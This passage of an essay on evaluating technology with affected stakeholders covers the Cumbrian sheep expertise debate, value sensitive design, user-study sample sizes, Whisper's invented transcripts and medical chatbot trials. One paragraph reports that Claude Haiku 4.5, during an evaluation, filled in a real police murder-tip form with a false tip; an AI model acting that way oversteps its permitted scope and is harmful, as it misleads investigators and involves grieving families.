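Collins and Evans credit the farmers with contributory expertise in hill sheep. To use it, the scientists needed only enough interactional expertise in farming to learn from the farmers, who did not have to become radiation experts. Because the scientists showed little interest in learning from them, Collins and Evans suggest that the farmers might have done better with a go-between, such as a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne himself. The AIDS activists managed without one because they had learned the researchers' language.

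Under this scheme, people without special expertise still have rights as citizens and stakeholders, but only on the political side of a decision, not the technical side. The same limit applies to scientists outside their own specialism. Supporters of such a third wave feared cases like the one described in an essay calling for it, which was reposted on the website AIDSTruth. In that case, President Thabo Mbeki's policies in South Africa denied antiretroviral drugs to pregnant women with HIV, and some people welcomed this as a blow against Western imperialism.

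### Who decides what the question is?

Wynne first answered Collins and Evans in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003). In his 2008 article, he denies ever claiming that the public knows better than scientists. He thinks Collins and Evans misunderstood what the dispute was about. They ask who is qualified to answer a technical question, but he wants to know who chose that question and what it leaves out. He thinks every citizen is qualified to help decide what a public issue is about, though not to calculate the risks.

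*Strife of Brian* (Antonsen and Nilsen, 2013), an interview with Wynne, gives an example. European regulators judge the harm from a genetically modified crop by comparing it with ordinary intensive farming. The crop may look no worse than what farmers already grow, but it could look needlessly damaging when compared with more ecological farming. Scientists can measure the harm in each case, but they cannot settle by measurement which comparison to make.

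Sheila Jasanoff, another STS scholar, responded to Collins and Evans in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003) and published her own proposal the same year in *Technologies of Humility*. She thinks the predictive methods governments rely on, such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, give too much weight to what experts already know how to measure. Toxicologists, for example, test chemicals one at a time, although people are exposed to many at once. She wants governments to add "technologies of humility", habits and procedures for dealing with what experts don't know. Governments would ask four questions about any project: what is its purpose, who will be hurt, who benefits, and how can we know?

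These questions would have been practical in Cumbria. The ban was meant to keep contaminated lamb off the market. It hurt hill farms with little valley grass and benefited the lowland farmers who bought marked sheep cheaply. Asking how anyone knew the ban would last three weeks might have led someone to check the soil.

Jasanoff thinks opening expert meetings to the public is not enough. People may arrive too late to propose an alternative, or may have to put their case in the language of risk assessment, which excludes some objections. She admits her four questions are untested. In *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America* (2022), she argues that experts who advise on policy must earn belief much as politicians do, partly by respecting diverse standpoints. This conflicts with the clean division Collins and Evans want between technical and political matters.

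### Testing the dispute on the sheep

Collins and Evans's account fits the technical mistakes well. The farmers could have saved the bentonite trial and corrected the advice about valley grass, because both depended on knowing hill sheep. But the most damaging mistake was the three-week forecast, and nothing in Wynne's interviews suggests that the farmers could have corrected it. Some ecologists told him afterwards that they had known the caesium would persist and had warned the government. People often claim such foresight after the event, and Wynne calls the question extremely complex. If the ecologists' account is right, the experts left out of the forecast were other scientists.

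Collins and Evans slightly overstate the farmers' knowledge by crediting them with long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grassland. Nobody had measured caesium on the fells before 1986, so the farmers could not have learned how it behaved there.

Wynne and Jasanoff make the stronger argument about how the restrictions ended. For a quarter of a century, officials checked whether each sheep was below 1,000 becquerels per kilogram. Then the Food Standards Agency, which had taken over food safety, asked how much radiation people would receive from eating the lamb. From surveys in 2010 and 2011, it estimated a yearly dose of at most 0.21 millisieverts for the more highly exposed consumers, well below the usual reference level of 1. The case for lifting the controls rested on this estimated dose and did not require every sheep to be below the old limit.

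Radiation scientists can estimate a dose, but they have no special authority to decide how much hardship farmers should bear to reassure shoppers. Farmers disagreed about this among themselves, and some of the younger ones thought the testing was essential to keep consumers' confidence. Collins and Evans would call this tradeoff the political side of the decision, which their scheme includes. But the limit looked purely technical for most of those 26 years, so someone first had to notice that it involved a choice.

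### Checking what affected people say

An evaluator who interviews an affected group will hear claims about facts mixed with claims about values and rights. They need different checks.

| Claim | Kind | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Hill sheep will lose condition behind fences | Fact | Fence in a few sheep and weigh them before starting the full trial |
| The counter is unreliable on a moving sheep | Fact | Repeat the readings, then compare them with readings from the carcass |
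| These experts have misled us before | Fact | Set their past statements beside what happened |
| Patients should judge which risks are worth running | Value | Ask a wide range of patients, and examine the reasons for and against |
| The government owes us compensation | Right | Read the rules of the scheme, then ask whether they are fair |

A factual claim deserves more weight when the speaker's work or life has given them a chance to learn the answer. Even then, a small trial can often check the claim quickly. For example, if a nurse says that a proposed AI alarm will go off whenever staff turn a patient over, the hospital can test this in an afternoon. The nurse may also say that patients have a right to know about the alarm, but that claim does not depend on how accurate the alarm is.

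Value claims can still rest on facts. *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials* (1997), a review in Times Higher Education, describes how Martin Delaney took an experimental drug for chronic hepatitis. It cured him but damaged the nerves in his feet, and the researchers stopped the trial because of such side effects. Delaney thought he had got a fair deal, and later campaigned for patients to have more say in AIDS trials. No data could show that he was wrong about what the cure was worth to him, but an evaluator can find out how common the nerve damage was and how many other patients would accept that risk for a cure once they knew the odds. The answers would show whether many patients agreed with Delaney, but someone would still have to decide whether to let willing patients take the risk.

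Some demands combine both kinds of claim. AIDS activists wanted trials to include more women, people from minorities and people who injected drugs. They argued that everyone deserved a fair chance of getting an experimental treatment, and that results from a narrow group might not hold for other patients. Researchers can test the second argument by comparing how a drug works in different groups. If it worked equally well in all of them, the scientific case for wider recruitment would be weaker, but the argument from fairness would be just as strong.

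## Who counts as affected, how are they found, and how many must be studied?

Affected people can correct a designer's mistake only if someone finds and asks them. HCI's best-known procedure for deciding whom to ask is value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and colleagues developed at the University of Washington from the early 1990s. Throughout a project, designers who follow it consider what people value, such as privacy or safety, and they include people who will never use the product.

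### Direct and indirect stakeholders

Value sensitive design combines three kinds of investigation, and designers move back and forth between them. In the conceptual investigation, they work out who has a stake in the technology, what those people value and where the values conflict. In the empirical investigation, they observe, survey or interview the people concerned. In the technical investigation, they study how existing products support or undermine these values, or build a feature that supports them better.

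A direct stakeholder operates the system or receives its output first-hand, while an indirect stakeholder is affected by it without using it. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (2006), Friedman, Kahn and Borning observe that makers of hospital record systems had designed for doctors, nurses and insurers, and had thought too little about the privacy of patients, who are indirect stakeholders.

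In one of their own projects, the researchers put large screens in windowless offices that showed live video of the plaza outside. The office workers were the direct stakeholders, and the people crossing the plaza were indirect ones. When the researchers surveyed people in the plaza, more women than men were concerned about their privacy. The researchers would have missed this if they had asked only the office workers whether they liked the view.

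Almost anyone can be an indirect stakeholder, so Friedman and colleagues suggest prioritizing people who would be strongly affected and large groups who would be moderately affected. A later technique, "value dams and flows", protects small groups further. Designers first drop any option that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object to, then choose among the rest according to what many people like. A minority can therefore block an option that would have won a vote, but only if the designers have included it among the stakeholders.

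The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in *What Values in Design?* (2011) that value sensitive design has no clear procedure for identifying stakeholders. Its supporters have since added aids such as stakeholder tokens, pieces that designers lay out and move around to see who is missing. These may help designers remember stakeholders, but the designers still have to identify each one themselves.

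### Harm to people who never used the system

Incident reports give some idea of how much an evaluator would miss by studying only users. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 publicly reported incidents from two databases. Two of the researchers read the reports and recorded who suffered harm, what kind, and what had gone wrong. The paper calls a system's developers, and the people and organisations that deliberately use it, "interacting stakeholders". Everyone else is "non-interacting", including other individuals, other organisations, communities and society at large.

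Most of the incidents harmed stakeholders who did not interact with the technology. The most common harms were to people's autonomy, such as when someone impersonated them with a faked video, and all but one of these harms affected someone other than the user. Organisations were also harmed. For example, several magazines closed their online submission pages after receiving many poor AI-written stories.

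An incident could have more than one cause. Li and colleagues recorded problems in how people used a system 301 times, and 198 incidents involved malicious use. They recorded problems in development and evaluation 118 times, including 56 cases in which a model presented something false as fact. These false statements were the most frequent cause of harm to people who interacted with a system, while people who did not interact with it were harmed mostly by what users chose to do. Li and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's capabilities mainly protect the people who use it.

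These counts cover what gets reported, which may differ a good deal from what happens. Journalists are more likely to cover a faked video of a politician than an error in a clinic's files. Both databases also define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over years rarely appear. The researchers also assumed the worst when they did not know how an incident had ended. For instance, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong.

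An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues, *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2024), found the opposite. In 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, the great majority of those harmed were interacting directly with the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which makes it easy to produce material about other people. That is plausible, but the earlier team sorted its incidents with language models instead of by hand, which may explain some of the difference. A hospital or a bank cannot use either study to estimate how likely its own system is to harm outsiders.

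### Why people do not use a technology

Some people who don't use a technology avoid it by choice, while others would use it if they could. In *Non-Users Also Matter* (2003), the STS scholar Sally Wyatt divided people who did not use the internet into four types.

| | Never used it | Used it and stopped |
|---|---|---|
| By choice | Resisters | Rejecters |
| Not by choice | Excluded | Expelled |

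Policymakers at the time tended to assume that non-users lacked access and would join once they had it. Cheaper connections can help people who are excluded or expelled, but not rejecters, who tried the internet and found it a waste of time. An evaluator who treats all non-users as future customers will not ask rejecters what put them off, even though they have used the product and have no reason to be loyal to it.

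Several kinds of patients did not use the Sichuan hospital's chatbot. Patients with access did not use it before most visits. Some may have preferred to talk to a doctor, and others may have been unable to open the link, but the hospital's usage records look the same in either case. Telling these patients apart would have required contacting people who had not used the chatbot. Walk-in patients, who never received a link, were excluded.

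### Publics form around a problem

A stakeholder list contains only the people its writers thought of. *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), by the philosopher John Dewey, gives a reason to expect gaps in such a list. It defines a public as everyone so seriously affected by the indirect consequences of other people's dealings that someone needs to look after those consequences. A public therefore has no members until there are consequences. *Issues Spark a Public into Being* (2005), by the STS scholar Noortje Marres, develops the idea. It argues that people become a public when they are caught up in an issue that existing institutions are failing to handle, and that they often have little else in common.

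The Cumbrian sheep farmers fit this description well. Nobody listing the stakeholders of a Soviet power station would have included them, and contaminated grass and a sales ban brought them together. Historians who look for relevant social groups face a similar limit.

Even a test meant to take place before any real use can involve people. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was evaluating one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about a killing. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found it in the site's records, marked as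 spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

The practical damage was therefore small. But the police pointed out that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators", and none of these people were involved in testing an AI model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of case as submitting a sensitive form on a real website, one of four kinds of unintended action it covers, and says the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

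The pages were chosen at random, so the evaluators could not have identified the families in advance by listing affected groups. They could still have protected the families by preventing the model from sending anything to a live website. Fortune reports that Anthropic is modifying its training to make further misbehaviour less likely, but this would not remove the risk. When evaluators cannot list the people a test might reach, they can reasonably limit its reach instead.

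### Example: a hospital that wants automatic transcripts

Suppose a hospital is considering software that records consultations and writes a transcript for the patient's notes. A first list of stakeholders might look like this.

| Who | Stake | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor who reads and signs the transcript | Direct | Misses an error, and is responsible for it |
| Records clerk who corrects transcripts | Direct | Has to check far more text than before |
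| Patient who reads the transcript online | Direct | Finds words that nobody said |
| Patient who never sees the transcript | Indirect | Receives treatment based on an error |
| Relative or interpreter in the room | Indirect | The software attributes their words to the patient |
| Patient who refuses recording | Indirect | Gets shorter notes from a doctor who has stopped typing |
| Typist who used to write up dictation | Indirect | Loses the job |

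The same patient can be a direct or an indirect stakeholder, depending on whether she reads the result. A more serious weakness of the table is that "patient" covers people who speak very differently, and a study of one transcription model found that these differences mattered.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on recorded interviews with 437 people in the United States, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury, often a stroke. The researchers cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about ten seconds each and ran them through Whisper once in April and once in May 2023. Text that Whisper invents tends to change from one run to the next, so they looked for segments where the two transcripts disagreed and contained more words than the person had spoken, and checked these by hand.

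In 187 segments, or 1.4%, Whisper added text that was not in the audio. One speaker described someone calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". Another was retelling *Cinderella*, and Whisper added a line thanking viewers for watching. The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages harmful because they described violence, contained invented facts such as names or illnesses, or falsely suggested an authority such as a newscaster.

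Invented text appeared disproportionately in transcripts of people who were silent for more of the recording, which is common in aphasia. Healthcare Brew (2024) pointed out that such errors could put inaccurate assessments into the records of patients with speech difficulties. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians were already using a tool built on Whisper, and that its maker, Nabla, deleted the original audio, so nobody could check a transcript against it later.

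A rate of about 1% per segment also adds up over a consultation, which contains many segments. Over the two runs, 312 of 26,280 transcripts contained invented text, or about 1.2%. At that rate, a ten-minute recording cut into 60 segments would have roughly an even chance of containing at least one invention. This calculation treats every segment as equally risky, but the risk is higher for people who pause a lot and lower for everyone else. The true rate may also be somewhat higher than 1.2%, because the study's method would miss an invention that was the same in both runs.

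### What has changed since the Whisper study

Whisper is still widely used. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, puts downloads of its large-v3 version at about 4.6 million a month, eight times those of its nearest open rival. This version wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise with no speech, and for 97.0% of 600 clips of music. The part of Whisper that produces text works like a language model. It was trained to write fluent sentences, and it continues to do so when there is little to hear.

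Researchers have found several partial remedies. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports cutting invented text on audio without speech by more than 80%. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the model's internal signals, which reduced the rate of invented text for large-v3 from 86.88% to 27.33% on the paper's own test set. Zolkepli retrained Whisper on both silence and speech, which lowered the rate on room noise from 61.9% to 2.4%. But on real recordings without voices, the retrained model still wrote words 47.8% of the time, down from 99.9%.

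A remedy can also create a new harm. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had trained it to output no text for noise. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-noise clips, but it picked up 41.1% of short phrases that were in the audio, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. A patient with aphasia may manage only a few words in an appointment, and leaving them out of the transcript could matter as much as adding words she never said.

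Switching to another product may not solve the problem either. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested three newer recognisers on recordings of noise, and they produced text for between 25% and 29% of the files. However, a news item in the AI Incident Database about Koenecke's study said that other widely used tools did not share Whisper's difficulty with long pauses.

Most of these later tests used audio with no speech in it. They show that the fault remains, but a hospital cannot use the failure rate on such clips to estimate the rate for its patients, particularly if the product removes silences before transcribing. It would have to test the finished product on recordings like its own, because results vary greatly with the recordings used. When Zolkepli searched existing collections for clips on which Whisper failed, these made up 54.70% of noisy YouTube audio and 0.01% of clean, carefully read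 speech.

### How many people does a study need?

In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (1993), Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer offered a way to calculate how many people a user study needs. Suppose a problem strikes a share *p* of people. One randomly chosen participant will escape it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* participants will all escape it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them runs into it is therefore

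1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Across the projects that Nielsen and Landauer examined, the average *p* was 0.31. At that rate, five users would find about 84% of the problems, which is the origin of HCI's popular rule that five users are enough. The rule works much less well for a harm concentrated in a small group. For example, if a fault in the transcription software affects 20% of a group that makes up 1% of patients, it affects only 0.2% of all patients.

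| Who takes part | Share struck | Chance that five people reveal it | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with an average usability problem | 31% | 84% | 9 |
| Members of the affected group | 20% | 67% | 14 |
| Patients chosen at random | 0.2% | 1% | 1,497 |

Recruiting from the right group cuts the number of participants needed by a factor of more than a hundred. If a hospital had a budget for 60 participants and chose 60 patients at random, it would have an 11% chance of seeing the fault at least once. For almost the same money, it could recruit 14 people from each of four groups it was worried about and have a 95% chance of seeing a fault of this size in any group that had it.

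The same formula helps interpret a study that found no harm. If none of *n* random participants is harmed, then with 95% confidence the harm affects fewer than about 3/*n* of people. A trial in which none of 100 patients was harmed is therefore compatible with harm to almost 3% of patients, or nearly 3,000 people a year in a hospital that sees 100,000.

Seeing a fault once may also not be enough. Testers can easily blame a single failure on the user, just as Ruth blamed herself when she could not plug in a printer in Woolgar's usability trials. A 95% chance of seeing the fault at least twice would require 22 members of the affected group instead of 14.

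### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The formula assumes that participants are a random sample of the people in question and that one person's experience does not affect another's. It also assumes that the problem will show up during the session and that somebody will notice it. A user's failure to find a button is obvious within minutes. Adding participants would not help with invented text, which is visible only to someone who compares the transcript with the recording, or with a false diagnosis in a patient's notes, which might harm the patient a year later.

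Using the average *p* for every problem overstates how many problems five users will find. Suppose half the problems in a product affect 60% of people and the other half affect 2%. The average is still 31%, which predicts that five users will find 84% of the problems. They will actually find about 99% of the common problems and 10% of the rare ones, or 54% overall. The rare problems they miss are the most likely to be confined to a small group.

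Larger tests support this criticism. In *Testing Web Sites* (2001), Jared Spool and Will Schroeder had 49 people shop on four websites, and the first five users found only about 35% of the problems. In *Beyond the Five-User Assumption* (2003), Laura Faulkner tested 60 people and drew many random sets of five from the results. The sets found 85% of the problems on average, which favors the rule, but one set found only 55%. With sets of 20, even the worst found 95%. A company normally runs one study, so it cannot tell whether its five users are a good set or a bad one.

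Nielsen's own advice was more careful than the slogan. He recommended several small rounds of testing, with repairs in between, and separate participants for groups of users who behave very differently. This is sensible for repairing an interface, since designers can catch in later rounds what they missed. A hospital deciding whether to buy a system may get only one chance to test it and needs to know whether anyone will be harmed, so it has much less reason to stop at five participants.

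### Reporting results group by group

Recruiting members of a small group achieves little if the researchers then average their results with everyone else's. Disaggregated evaluation scores each group separately. Zolkepli found that another Malay version of Whisper had the same error rate as large-v3 on a standard English test, 3.5%. Testing both models on 58 languages and scoring each language separately revealed a difference that the English test had not. Large-v3 got fewer than 15% of characters wrong in 35 languages, but the Malay version managed this in only two. In a typical language, the Malay version added so many characters that it made more errors than there were characters in the correct transcript.

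Groups also overlap, and a harm may fall on people who belong to two of them. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), by the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, describes a lawsuit that failed for this reason. Black women sued General Motors, which had hired no Black women before 1964 and later laid off its most recent hires first. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had long employed women, although those women were white. It also refused to let the plaintiffs combine their race and sex discrimination claims.

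In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found the same pattern in software. They tested three commercial products that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. A year later, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji retested the same companies' products and found that the worst error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 17%.

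Every additional division leaves fewer people in each group. Koenecke's 437 speakers included 27 African Americans. Dividing those 27 by sex and by whether they had aphasia would give four groups averaging fewer than seven people. In a group of seven, a second person with a problem raises the rate from 14% to 29%. Researchers who want results for overlapping groups have to recruit for them from the beginning.

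### Finding groups that nobody suspects

All of this requires the evaluator to already suspect that a particular group might be affected. A team recruits 14 people with aphasia because it has wondered whether aphasia matters. Koenecke and colleagues had reason to wonder because earlier research had found that speech recognisers did badly with several kinds of speech impairment. A team can think of more groups by brainstorming or asking a language model, but it may still leave out the one that matters.

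One way around this is to sort results by what people do instead of who they are. Silence likely triggered Whisper to invent text, and it is easy to measure. A hospital could rank its test recordings by how much silence they contain and check the top tenth by hand. Those would include patients with aphasia, people who stammer, people searching for a word in their second language, and people too upset to speak, without anyone having to think of these groups first. This method works only if the evaluator has some idea of what triggers the errors.

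Snowball sampling needs less prior knowledge. Researchers start with a few participants and ask each to suggest others, who suggest others in turn. In the hospital, they might begin with three patients of a speech therapist. Whom they find depends a good deal on how they word the request. Asking "who else has aphasia?" will lead to more people with aphasia, while "who else has trouble making themselves understood here?" might lead to a man with a breathing tube or a woman who relies on her daughter to interpret.

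People mostly suggest others they know, so a chain of referrals tends to stay within one social circle and miss isolated people. Starting several chains in unconnected places helps, for instance with a therapist, a hospital porter and a local refugee charity. But the participants are still not a random sample, so the results cannot show how common a problem is among all patients.

With open recruitment, the hospital invites anyone who has had a problem to come forward. This can bring in groups that neither the evaluator nor the first participants had thought of. Volunteers are more likely than other patients to have a complaint, which helps the evaluator find harms but makes those harms look more common than they are. A larger problem is that people can respond only if they know the system exists and has affected them. A patient who has never seen her transcript will not know that it contains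 an invented illness. The hospital would need to send patients their transcripts during the trial, with an easy way to report mistakes, including by phone for those who do not read well.

If these reports point to a group that nobody had considered, the hospital can recruit at least 14 people from that group and test the software with them. To learn how many patients the problem affects, the hospital then needs a random sample of the group and an estimate of the group's size.

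## What do studies with real users show that tests of the system alone do not?

After finding the right participants, an evaluator decides what to ask them to do. HCI researchers choose among several kinds of user study, each of which can answer some questions about a system but not others.

| Design | What researchers do | What it can establish | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory task | Give everyone the same job and record errors and time | Whether people can do that job with the system | The researchers chose the job and removed the usual interruptions |
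| Think-aloud session | Ask people to say what they are thinking as they work | Where people misread the system | Talking can change how people work |
| Diary study | Ask people to record what happens over days or weeks | What using the system is like in ordinary life, including rare or private moments | People record only what they notice and care to write down |
| Field observation | Watch people use the system where they live or work | How the building, the workload and other people affect its use | The places may not be typical, and people may behave differently with a researcher present |
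| Randomised experiment | Decide by lot who gets the system | Whether the system caused a difference | It covers only the outcomes the researchers measured, and often doesn't explain them |

How researchers word a request to participants can matter as much as the design. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can say what is on their mind with little effect on how they do a task, but that asking them to explain themselves changes how they do it. So a participant who says "I'm looking for the print button" gives good evidence of what she was doing, but if a researcher asks "why did you press that?", she may give a reason she made up afterwards.

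### Suchman's photocopier

In the early 1980s, users complained that a new Xerox photocopier was too complicated. Researchers at the company's Palo Alto laboratory attached a help system to a copier. The system displayed instructions one step at a time and used the copier's sensors to infer which step the user had reached. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman filmed newcomers trying to use it, and analysed the films in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She had them work in pairs, because two people with a shared problem talk about it without prompting.

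Suchman transcribed the films in four columns. One recorded what users said and did that the machine could not detect, and another recorded the few actions it could detect, such as pressing a button. The other two recorded what the machine displayed and what the designers had meant by it. Users pointed, argued and misread the display, and almost all of this went in the column for what the machine could not detect.

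An instruction that appeared twice, for example, could mean that users should repeat the step for the next page or that their last attempt had failed. Users had to guess which meaning the designers intended, based on what had just happened. If they guessed wrong, their next action might still fit some step in the program, so the machine would continue as if nothing had gone wrong.

Suchman concluded that people respond to the situation in front of them rather than simply carrying out a plan. A canoeist may study some rapids and choose a route, which helps her get into a good position, but once in the water she responds to the current. The help system's designers had assumed that users would follow a plan that the machine could recognise from a few button presses.

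Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied in *Situated Action* (1993) that theories of planning can accommodate people who keep revising their plans. They may be right about the psychology, but the help system still could not detect most of what made users revise their plans. A test of the system alone would have checked that each instruction suited the state of the copier, and the system could have passed it while users were completely lost.

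### An eye-disease system in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina and can cause blindness if not treated in time. In Thailand, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to specialists elsewhere, who took up to ten weeks to report back. Google had built a model that could grade a photograph within minutes and had performed about as well as specialists on stored images.

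For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), researchers visited 11 clinics over eight months, watched nurses use the model and interviewed them. Only two clinics had a dedicated room that nurses could darken to help patients' pupils widen and get clearer photographs. The developers had set a high standard for image quality so that the model would not diagnose from poor photographs, and in the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%). One nurse said she could still read some of the blurry images it rejected.

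The model also needed an internet connection. At one clinic with a slow connection, a nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that she had screened only ten in the first two hours.

Under the original rules, any patient with an unreadable image had to see an eye specialist. A room that was too bright could make an image unreadable, and the patient could then face a long journey and lose a day's pay. Some nurses therefore discouraged patients from taking part. Beede's own account, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), describes how the team then changed the protocol so that specialists would review an unreadable image alongside the patient's records before anyone decided on a referral. This reduced unnecessary travel and missed work.

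When a system rejects a doubtful image, it makes no diagnosis, so it can't make an error that would lower its accuracy. A developer looking only at accuracy would have little reason to relax the standard for images, since the burden of each rejection falls on a patient.

A larger trial, which overlapped with the fieldwork, confirmed that the model was accurate. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The model caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked the same images. Both correctly cleared about 95% of people without sight-threatening disease. About one in five patients flagged by the model did not have such disease, a slightly lower proportion than for the specialists.

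The trial excluded people whose eyes nobody could photograph. It referred 31.5% of the rest, some because their images were unreadable or their vision was poor. The accuracy figure can be good despite all the trouble in the clinics, because it doesn't include patients' journeys. Google has since licensed the model to companies in India and Thailand, and announced in 2024 that the companies planned to provide six million free screenings over ten years.

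*Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) combines fieldwork on an English programme to prevent falls with a review of 22 long-running studies, and identifies eleven kinds of problem that appear when AI systems are in use. A test on stored data would not have revealed the problems at two hospitals. In one, software wrote medical histories for doctors who rarely received them, because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them. The other changed the sensitivity of a blood test while it was installing a warning system that used the results.

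### What speech errors cost the speaker

Developers usually score a speech recogniser by its word error rate, the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the person said. Allison Koenecke and colleagues used this measure in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020) to test products from five large companies. The average error rate was nearly twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers, and the gap was wider among the worst transcripts. About 23% of clips from Black speakers had an error rate above 0.5, which makes a transcript close to useless, compared with 1.6% of clips from white speakers.

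These figures weight every wrong word equally. If someone asks a phone to call her sister and the recogniser gets one word in five wrong, the score is 0.2 whether the wrong word is "my" or "sister". The figures also leave out what the speaker does next. In *"I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive"* (2021), Zion Mengesha and colleagues at Google and Stanford studied this by asking 30 African Americans to keep diaries of their experiences with voice technology.

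The errors made participants think about their race and where they came from, and many felt the technology was not made for people like them. Participants also changed how they spoke to be understood. A user who drops her usual accent hides the problem from the company, because its recorded error rate goes down. Star similarly hid her problem from the restaurant by scraping the onions off her own hamburger.

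Thirty diaries cannot show how common these experiences are. All the participants were African American, so the study also cannot show whether errors affect Black users differently from white ones. Kimi Wenzel and colleagues later tested this in *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (2023), randomly assigning 108 Black and white participants to use a voice assistant that made either many errors or few. Black participants who used the error-prone version felt more self-conscious and had lower self-esteem than those who used the better one. White participants did not show this pattern. So even a recogniser with the same error rate for everyone might harm Black users more.

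The diaries suggested an effect that nobody had measured, and the experiment then showed that errors could cause it. In 2025, Howard University and Google released 600 hours of recorded African American English to help developers reduce those errors.

### A chatbot that knew the answer and users who did not get it

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between testing a system alone and testing it with people. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common problems, such as gallstones or a sudden severe headache. For each, they agreed on the right level of care from five options, ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

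Between August and October 2024, researchers asked 1,298 adults in Britain to imagine themselves in one or two of these scenarios and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth, a control group, used whatever they normally would at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Everyone then chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group.

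When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, roughly the difference between one person in three and a little under one in two.

The models alone were much weaker at choosing the level of care, with 56.3% correct. Their users chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. But participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, so a satisfaction survey would have been misleading.

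The conversations show where the information was lost.

| Stage | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model reads the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| The model mentions one while chatting with a participant | About 69% |
| The participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

Much of the first loss came from information that users left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and just seven of those users added more symptoms later. In one scenario, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

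The models made mistakes of their own. One gave a user part of an American phone number and then recommended the Australian emergency line.

The second loss was larger. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct. Participants ended up naming an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. Like the users of Suchman's copier, they had to work out what the machine's output meant for their own case.

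### Why exams and simulated patients missed it

The models' exam scores were poor predictors of these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the pass mark of 60%. But in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. An exam question includes the important symptoms, so it cannot test whether a model would have learned them from a user. It also doesn't test whether a user would understand the answer and act on it.

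A simulated participant is a language model prompted to answer as a member of some group would. The researchers repeated the experiment with 300 conversations in which GPT-4o played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. Each combination of model and scenario had ten simulated patients, and in 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten got the level of care right or all ten got it wrong. Real participants' answers varied a good deal.

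Simulated users were also poor at showing which scenarios would cause trouble for real users. Their scores only weakly predicted real users' choices about care, and did not predict whether real users would name a relevant condition. This is probably because a language model given a list of symptoms uses medical knowledge that real users lack to mention the ones that matter. Telling the model to act as if it lacked that knowledge did not remove the advantage.

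### Were the models too old and the patients too healthy?

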